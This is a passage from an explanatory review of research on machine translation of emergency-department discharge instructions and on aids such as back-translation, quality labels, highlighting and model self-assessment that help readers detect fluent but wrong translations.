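Patients leaving an American emergency department get written instructions, often with a few lines the doctor has typed just for them. Most hospitals can reach an interpreter by phone and have standard leaflets in several languages. But *A Pragmatic Assessment of Google Translate for Emergency Department Instructions* (Taira et al., 2021) reports that hospitals often have no way to translate a personal note at short notice, such as one telling the patient to come to the eye clinic at 8 am on Thursday. The best solution is for an interpreter to read the note aloud in the patient's language, but many doctors use machine translation because it is quicker.

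Khoong, Steinbrook and colleagues (2019), in *Assessing the Use of Google Translate for Spanish and Chinese Translations*, tested the safety of using the neural system Google introduced in 2017 to translate medical instructions. They used 100 sets of instructions, 647 sentences in all, with extra weight on changes to medication. Google translated them into Spanish and Chinese, and bilingual translators put the results back into English for comparison with the originals. The Spanish translations were 92% accurate and the Chinese translations 81%.

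They also judged which errors could seriously harm a patient, and reports of their paper differ on what the resulting figures, 2% for Spanish and 8% for Chinese, are percentages of. NEJM Journal Watch gives them as shares of all the translated sentences, while Medical Xpress (2019), which carried the university's press release, gives them as shares of the inaccurate ones. The difference is large:

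| Sentences out of 647 | Spanish | Chinese |
|---|---|---|
| Inaccurate | about 52 | about 123 |
| Potentially harmful, if the percentages are of all sentences | about 13 | about 52 |
| Potentially harmful, if they are of inaccurate sentences | about 1 | about 10 |

The first reading is probably right, since Physician's Weekly also applies the percentages to the Spanish and Chinese sentences. In that case, about a quarter of the inaccurate Spanish sentences and two-fifths of the inaccurate Chinese ones could have caused serious harm. Patients receive sets of instructions averaging six or seven sentences. If harmful errors fell at random, 12% of the Spanish sets and 42% of the Chinese ones would contain at least one. Errors probably cluster in badly written notes, which would lower both figures.

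Most of the harmful errors started with typing or grammar mistakes in the doctor's English, which an English reader would have understood anyway. After translation, the patient may no longer be able to see that anything was wrong with the sentence. Kurtzman reports in the university's account of the study that the researchers therefore advised doctors to hand over the English as well, so that relatives who read it could compare the two. Khoong still thought an imperfect translation was better than none. She described a patient with a neck injury who did not know to put on the cervical collar, and later came back with the collar in one hand and the English instructions in the other, asking what they meant.

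Taira and colleagues had native speakers of seven languages judge Google's translations of 20 common discharge instructions, 400 judgements in total. The translations kept the overall meaning in 82.5% of cases, ranging from 94% for Spanish to 55% for the weakest language. The raters were volunteers, and standard phrases are easier to translate than the notes doctors type in a hurry. In *Google Translate for ED Discharge Instructions ‘Not Ready for Prime Time’*, Taira and colleagues concluded that emergency staff should not rely on Google Translate.

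These figures describe systems that are now several years old. *Assessment of Artificial Intelligence-based Translation Tools for Emergency Department Discharge Instructions* compares Google Translate with the language model ChatGPT-4 on instructions in Albanian, Portuguese and Vietnamese. A hospital's medical translators judged the results. Overall scores were similar, but ChatGPT-4 did significantly better in Albanian and made no harmful errors. That is encouraging, although a sample without harmful errors doesn't rule them out. After 100 translations without one, for example, the true rate could still be as high as 3%. According to the study, people still need to check the output, and ChatGPT-4 is no longer a current model either.

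All three studies measure translation quality, and none asked patients what they believed or did. The evaluators could compare two versions of the text, but in the hospital the doctor cannot read the Vietnamese and the patient does not know what the doctor wrote. A patient might follow a wrong instruction because it reads well, because it comes from a hospital or because they have no other information, and rates of harmful errors don't show which.

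### Users who learn when to doubt

Some people who depend on machine translation don't take it at face value. Mary Nurminen, a translation researcher at Tampere University in Finland, has studied patent professionals, who often use machine translation to read foreign patents. These experienced users adjust their trust to the task. A rough translation may be enough to rule out an irrelevant patent, while a legal decision may justify paying for a human translation. They can also rely on their knowledge of the technical field and on the drawings that patents usually include.

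However, knowing when a decision needs a better translation is a different skill from spotting a fluent error. In the experiment with spoken French, people learned after every question whether relying on the machine had worked, but only those with intermediate or fluent French got better at choosing which sentences to replace. Professionals who judge the stakes well may still overlook a plausible mistake in a document they consider unimportant.

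Clinicians have developed checks that do not require them to read the patient's language. *Reliable and Safe Use of Machine Translation in Medical Settings* (Mehandru, Robertson and Salehi, 2022) reports that clinicians translate the output back into English, use gestures and other non-verbal communication, and test whether the patient has understood. Researchers have since tested back-translation with physicians. Testing the patient's understanding works whether or not the translation reads well. If the parent in the role-play had asked the nanny what he would do if the child ate a cashew, an answer about stubbornness would have exposed the mistake.

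## Which aids help readers notice errors

Most people cannot learn a language or hire a translator before acting on a message, so researchers have tested aids that might help them judge translations. An aid can fail by reassuring people about bad translations, or by making them so suspicious that they reject good ones. Researchers therefore look for appropriate reliance, which means accepting good translations and rejecting bad ones.

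Some studies also ask people how sure they are of each decision, on a scale from 1 to 5, and combine the two answers into a confidence-weighted accuracy:

score = average over all decisions of (+c/5 if right, −c/5 if wrong)

Here c is the person's confidence. With a confidence of 4, a person earns 0.8 for rejecting a bad translation and loses 0.8 for accepting it. People who guess score about zero, however confident they are.

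In most of these experiments, the person using the aid could read the original but not the translation, like a doctor giving a translated note to a patient. Readers who see only a fluent translation are in the opposite position. The fluency of a Chinese translation cannot mislead a doctor who knows no Chinese, but many aids show her something in English, and its fluency can mislead her.

### Back-translation

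The simplest aid is to translate the text back into the source language with the same system and compare the result with the original. Many translation apps let people reverse the direction with one click.

Comparing a back-translation with the original is unreliable because the text has been machine-translated twice. One doctor wrote that a patient was in hospital after losing consciousness when someone placed an IV. Google's Chinese version, translated back into English, read "You are in the hospital because you lose consciousness after the vein injection." Chinese verbs have no tense, so the odd present tense may come only from the translation back into English. The doctor can't tell which translation caused which oddity.

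Back-translation can also hide a mistake. The Slovene geology text described earlier used the word for rain and snow where the English meant a mineral coming out of water. Translated back, that word would probably become "precipitation", which matches the original and conceals the error. The mummy's ghost that was mistranslated as the mother's ghost would probably come back as "the mother's ghost", and anyone would see the error. Back-translation is therefore weakest where one word in the source language has both the right meaning and the wrong one.

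Suppose, using invented numbers, that 20 of 100 translations are wrong, that back-translation hides 30% of the errors, and that it makes 10% of the good translations look wrong. Then 22 translations look wrong, and 14 of them are. The check is useful, but six of the 78 translations that look fine are also wrong.

Zouhar, Novák and colleagues (2021), in *Backtranslation Feedback Improves User Confidence in MT, Not Quality*, tested how people use back-translation and two other aids. Their 52 participants, nearly all native English speakers, saw screenshots of web forms, such as a hotel booking page with a special request filled in. They wrote the request in English, saw a system's translation into Czech or Estonian, and could reword the English until they were satisfied. Then they rated their confidence in the translation from 1 to 5. For each form, the researchers randomly chose which of three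 aids to show: a back-translation, red highlighting on English words that might have caused errors, or a list of suggested paraphrases. Native speakers of Czech and Estonian later rated the translations.

Back-translation raised confidence by about 0.6 points, but the quality of the final translations rose by only about a tenth of a point, which was not significant. Across all the conditions, the correlation between confidence and overall quality was just 0.14, partly because most of the translations were good and so varied little in quality.

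Some participants used the aids to fix real errors. One wrote that he taught his son English with a television series, and the Czech translation rendered "English" as "Englishman". Adding the word "language" corrected this. Another changed "has expired" to "out of date" in a question about an identity card, and the Czech translation then used a word meaning "obsolete".

The drafts people abandoned suggest why the gain in quality was so small. When participants had only the back-translation and reworded their English, the Czech or Estonian translation matched the new English better than the old translation had matched the old English, by 0.33 points. But the new English matched the request on the form less well, by 0.24 points. Participants had found wording that the machine translated better, but lost some of what they were supposed to say. That loss could be smaller than measured, because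 raters may have counted harmless rewording as a change of meaning. The translation's match with the request on the form improved by only 0.10 points, which could be chance.

The other aids did worse. Paraphrases raised confidence somewhat but did not improve quality. The highlighting relied on a detector that often missed errors or flagged correct words, and participants said it was not useful. The published table has a mistake that affects both comparisons. Its results for paraphrases alone are identical to those for no aid, yet they are marked as significantly different. Confidence also depended on things other than accuracy. Participants were as confident with a fast Czech system as with the slower and better one it imitated, perhaps because the quick responses encouraged them to experiment.

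However, participants in this experiment could only improve a translation, not reject it, so the experiment did little to test whether back-translation helps people reject a dangerous one.

### Physicians with a quality label or a back-translation

In *Physician Detection of Clinical Harm in Machine Translation*, Mehandru, Agrawal and colleagues (2023) asked 65 physicians who knew no Chinese to read 28 sentences from six real sets of emergency department instructions, each with Google's Chinese translation. The physicians decided whether they would give the translation to a patient who reads only Chinese. The researchers told them to assume that an interpreter had already gone through the instructions with the patient and to ignore legal concerns.

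The physicians first judged the sentences without help. Then 35 of them saw the sentences again with a back-translation, and 30 saw them with a label from a quality estimation system, a program that scores a translation without a human translation for comparison. The possible labels were that the translation was consistent with the source, retained most of the meaning, or missed significant parts. Three bilingual physicians had independently judged the Chinese translations, found 13 of the 28 inadequate, and agreed on how much harm each could do.

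The labels raised the average confidence-weighted score from 11.2 to 19.6 (the scores appear to be multiplied by 100). Back-translation barely changed it, from 7.9 to 8.6. If every physician had a confidence of 4, the final scores would mean that about 62% of decisions were right with labels and 55% with back-translation. Both figures are modest for a yes-or-no choice, where random guessing would be right about half the time.

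The result was reversed for the translations most likely to harm a patient. The table shows how many physicians made the right decision on seven sentences the researchers selected.

| What the instruction was about | Risk from the Chinese version | Right with back-translation | Right with label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epilepsy diagnosis and three drugs | life-threatening | 97% | 80% |
| Doses of two antibiotics | high | 94% | 53% |
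| Surgeons draining the patient's knee | high | 91% | 37% |
| Drinking enough fluids | moderate | 89% | 40% |
| The cause of a fainting fit | moderate | 80% | 23% |
| Not drinking or driving on a painkiller | moderate | 71% | 43% |
| Painkillers to avoid | mild | 31% | 23% |

The labels were often wrong for risky translations. Of the nine translations that carried at least a moderate risk, two had the best label, five had the middle one, and only two had the label that would most clearly have warned a physician. A doctor could reasonably hand over a text that "retains most of the meaning" without realising that the missing part was a dose.

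Back-translation seems to have made physicians more suspicious in general. They did better than the label group on inadequate translations and worse on adequate ones. Refusing every translation would have been the right decision for the 13 inadequate ones but not for the 15 adequate ones. The physicians didn't go that far, but clumsy back-translations probably led them to reject some good Chinese. Whether the added suspicion is worthwhile depends on what the patient gets instead. Refusing a translation does little harm if an interpreter is available, but it can also hurt a patient who goes home with English instructions, as the one with the neck injury did.

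The physicians had little confidence in using either aid at work, rating it 2.6 out of 5 for the labels and 1.6 for back-translation, although back-translation had caught more of the dangerous errors. They mostly said they would prefer a plain statement of whether the translation was correct, an explanation of where it went wrong, and medically meaningful error categories.

### Four aids on the same sentences

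Ki, Duh and Carpuat (2025), in *Should I Share this Translation?*, tested something close to that wish list. They asked English speakers who knew little or no Spanish to imagine a Spanish-speaking neighbour during the COVID-19 pandemic. For each of 20 sentences of health information, participants decided whether the Spanish was safe to share or needed checking by a bilingual person first. They decided once without help and again after seeing one of four aids:

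- coloured highlights on the Spanish words that a program had identified as errors
- a written assessment by a language model, in fewer than three sentences
- a back-translation
- a table of questions about the English sentence, answered once from the original and once from the back-translation, with matching answers in orange and differing ones in blue

After five bilingual people judged the translations, the researchers chose ten safe ones and ten unsafe ones. The analysis included 72 people in four groups of 18. The table shows their decisions before and after they saw the aid, calculated from the published counts.

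| Aid | Good translations accepted | Bad translations rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Highlights on the Spanish | 73% → 75% | 47% → 54% |
| Language model's assessment | 73% → 69% | 53% → 68% |
| Back-translation | 69% → 81% | 51% → 62% |
| Question table | 78% → 85% | 54% → 69% |

Without an aid, participants caught about half of the bad translations, no better than chance. Every aid raised that share. Back-translation and the question table also helped people recognise good translations, but the language model's assessment made them slightly more likely to reject good ones. Even with the question table, people would have shared nearly a third of the bad translations.

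The highlights failed because a coloured Spanish word means nothing to someone who can't read Spanish. One participant complained that the aid never explained what the marked words meant. The group given highlights also reported the highest mental burden.

The language model's assessments misled participants most often, leading them to change a right decision to a wrong one in 13.3% of cases, compared with 7.2% for back-translation and 7.8% for the question table. Yet participants rated all three aids equally helpful, at 4.39 out of 5. Like a fluent mistranslation, a short assessment in clear English is pleasant to read and hard to check.

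Ki and colleagues explain the pattern by whether an aid gives a verdict or gives people material to compare. With a question table, a participant could see that one answer was "mild" and the other "severe". That explanation is plausible, but the physicians' results don't fully fit it, since a plain label improved their overall decisions and a back-translation did not. The tasks also differed. Researchers had created some of the errors in the COVID sentences by deliberately altering correct translations, and such errors may be more likely than natural ones to show up in a back-translation.

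The ranking of the four aids is less certain than the paper suggests. The group with the question table was already the most accurate before it saw the table. Its accuracy rose by 10.6 percentage points, against 11.3 for back-translation, so the two aids helped about equally. The standard errors for comparing groups also match a calculation that treats each group's 360 answers as independent, although they came from 18 people judging the same 20 sentences. Given how much individuals varied, the question table's lead over the highlights is borderline, and its lead over the language model's assessments could be chance. The question table also relies on a back-translation, so, like the back-translation aid, it would not show an error that translating back corrects.

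Fewer than half of real translations are bad. If only five in every 100 were unsafe and people behaved as they did with the question table, they would reject about 14 good translations and three or four bad ones. That is still better than without help, when they would have rejected about 21 good translations and two or three bad ones. But about four in five of their rejections would be wrong, so they may soon stop acting on their suspicions.

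The experiment did not test anyone in the neighbour's position, receiving a translation. Ki and colleagues point out that a Spanish speaker would need different aids. She could read the highlighted words, but a back-translation into English would not help her, and the assessment would have to be in Spanish. Highlights might therefore help the recipient of a translation more than the sender.

### Highlights for people who know both languages

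Marking the differences in both texts helps more when the reader knows both languages. In *Explaining with Contrastive Phrasal Highlighting*, Briakou, Goyal and Carpuat (2023) showed bilingual people pairs of phrases that a program had flagged as mismatched. In a sentence about the song "The Maple Leaf Forever", for instance, the program would mark "national anthem" in the English and the words for a patriotic song in the French.

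In one experiment, people compared English sentences with French or Spanish versions and looked for small differences in meaning, such as "a senior role" in place of "the title of executive producer". Each language pair had 12 participants, and half of them saw highlights. The participants with highlights found the differences more accurately and agreed with each other more. On a measure where 1 is perfect agreement, they scored 0.66 for French and 0.52 for Spanish, compared with 0.51 and 0.33 for those without highlights. For the accuracy results, the researchers accepted a 10% risk of a false positive, twice the usual level.

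A second experiment used 50 English translations of Portuguese texts, 20 of which had serious errors. Ten of these had errors of the kind that machines sometimes make, such as an invented phrase. In the other ten, the researchers had changed a word or two to reverse the meaning, for example "benefits" to "harms". Five people judged each translation with highlights and five without.

Without help, these bilingual readers often missed the reversed sentences. They tended to notice the invented phrases, perhaps because of the extra length, but sometimes rated them as minor. The highlights significantly increased the share of reversed sentences that readers found, but made no clear difference for invented phrases and did not reliably reduce false alarms. The improvement on reversed sentences is the best evidence that an aid can expose a misleading translation, because "harms" reads as naturally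 as "benefits" and readers can detect the change only by comparing the translation with the source.

Participants liked the highlights, but some found that many marked phrases were good translations. Others worried that they would stop looking at the unmarked text and miss errors there.

Han and colleagues tested two aids for people reading English translations of spoken French. Fifteen people saw highlights on suspect English words, 15 saw a transcript of what the system had heard, and 15 had no help. The highlights raised accuracy, but people relied on them and learned less about when the system fails. People who saw transcripts learned more, probably because a misheard word shows where an error came from. The highlights were better than a real product could offer, since the program that made them had access to a correct English version.

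### Learning what the recipient understood

The clinicians described earlier checked their translations by testing whether the patient had understood. In *OUVIA*, Attanasio, Savoldi and colleagues (2026) measured how learning whether the recipient understood affects the sender's opinion. They had 174 people who knew no Portuguese record short requests in English, such as a question to a pharmacist or a hotel, which one of four systems translated into Portuguese. The speakers were white Americans, Black Americans and native speakers of Hindi.

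A Portuguese speaker then read each translation and answered up to ten questions about it. A bilingual person marked the answers and scored the translation. The original speakers rated their satisfaction, trust and willingness to use the translation in real life, first without any information about its quality, then after seeing these results. The table shows the average of the three ratings, out of five.

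| Speakers | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| White Americans | 4.06 | 3.87 |
| Black Americans | 3.68 | 3.48 |
| Native speakers of Hindi | 3.76 | 3.35 |

People who could not read the translation had been somewhat too optimistic. The Hindi speakers, who received worse translations on average, lowered their ratings by about twice as much as the other groups. Ratings also became more varied in every group, as one would expect if the speakers had begun to tell good translations from bad.

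The lower ratings do not show that the speakers would make better decisions, though, because they were playing a role and faced no consequences if a translation failed. Their answers to the three questions were so alike that the researchers merged them, which suggests that a questionnaire cannot easily separate trust from the intention to rely on something. Attanasio and colleagues also report that the share of questions answered correctly predicted the final ratings better than standard quality scores did. This is not very surprising, because the speakers had just seen which questions the Portuguese reader got wrong.

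Needing a bilingual person to mark the translation is a further obstacle, since anyone who has one at hand could ask them to translate instead. A sender can still get part of the benefit by asking the other person to explain the message in their own words. The reply also passes through the translator, but if a hotel clerk's reply names the wrong night, the sender can tell there has been a misunderstanding, even if the reply reads well.

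### When a model rates its own confidence

Someone who translates with a chatbot can ask how sure it is. In *Speaking in Self-Assessing Tongues*, Marashian, Palmer and von der Wense (2026) examined whether the answer is informative. They used translations from English into Chinese, Czech, Hindi, Japanese and Russian by two openly available language models, Llama 3 and Aya 23, in which people had already marked the errors. They asked the same models to judge the translations without revealing whose they were. The models either listed the parts they doubted or rated each word or fragment of a word, with a number or a label from "very uncertain" to "very certain".

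The ratings were poor at finding errors. The researchers measured this with F1, a score that combines the share of flagged words that are wrong with the share of wrong words that are flagged. A perfect score is 1. Averaged over the five languages, the methods scored between 0.10 and 0.17, compared with about 0.05 for random flags. At 0.17, a model that flagged as many words as were wrong would be right about only one flag in six and would miss about five errors in six.

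Labels matched the accuracy of the translations more closely than numbers did. When the models gave a number for each word, it differed by about 25 percentage points on average from the share of words that were correct. With labels, the gap was about 10 points. At least for Llama 3, the ratings mostly understated how often the translations were correct.

The model's internal probabilities, which most users never see, were no better at finding errors. A model may split its probability between two equally good synonyms, which lowers the probability of both, or assign a high probability to a wrong word. Both models date from 2024, and newer ones may rate their own translations more accurately. Marashian and colleagues did not test users, so it is unknown how people would react to a translation in which one in six warnings is correct. The results for highlights in Zouhar and colleagues' experiment,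 which used a similarly weak detector, are not encouraging.

### Teaching people what to expect

Another approach is to teach users about machine translation instead of changing the interface. Translation scholars use the term "machine translation literacy" for an understanding of how these systems work, where they fail and when a translation is good enough. *An Interdisciplinary Approach to Human-Centered Machine Translation* (2025) describes what ordinary users lack compared with professional translators. Translators usually specialise in a field such as law or medicine, and they ask for a brief that explains what a text is for. Many users think translation is an exact science, or something any bilingual person can do, and never consider the text's purpose.

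Teaching readers about machine translation has wide support, but little research has measured its effects. Xiao and colleagues note that most teaching has taken place at universities, and that the general public is harder to reach because people's needs differ so much. They suggest turning their museum task into a training exercise, since even a small loss prompted visitors to reconsider using the system. They did not test whether visitors made better decisions afterwards.

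Han and colleagues' experiment comes closest to measuring the effect of training, although it gave people practice and feedback rather than lessons. Practice helped only people with intermediate or fluent French. Those with intermediate French improved fastest, perhaps because fluent speakers did well from the start.

The experiment had no group that practised without feedback, so some of the improvement may come from learning the scoring rules. More seriously for teaching, people learned most from incomplete or unnatural English, which fluent mistranslations don't contain. A course that taught people to watch for clumsy wording could leave them more confident in fluent mistranslations, the errors that matter most. It seems better to teach habits that don't depend on how a text reads, such as asking the other person to repeat the message or paying for a translator when a mistake would be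 expensive, but no experiment has compared the two approaches.
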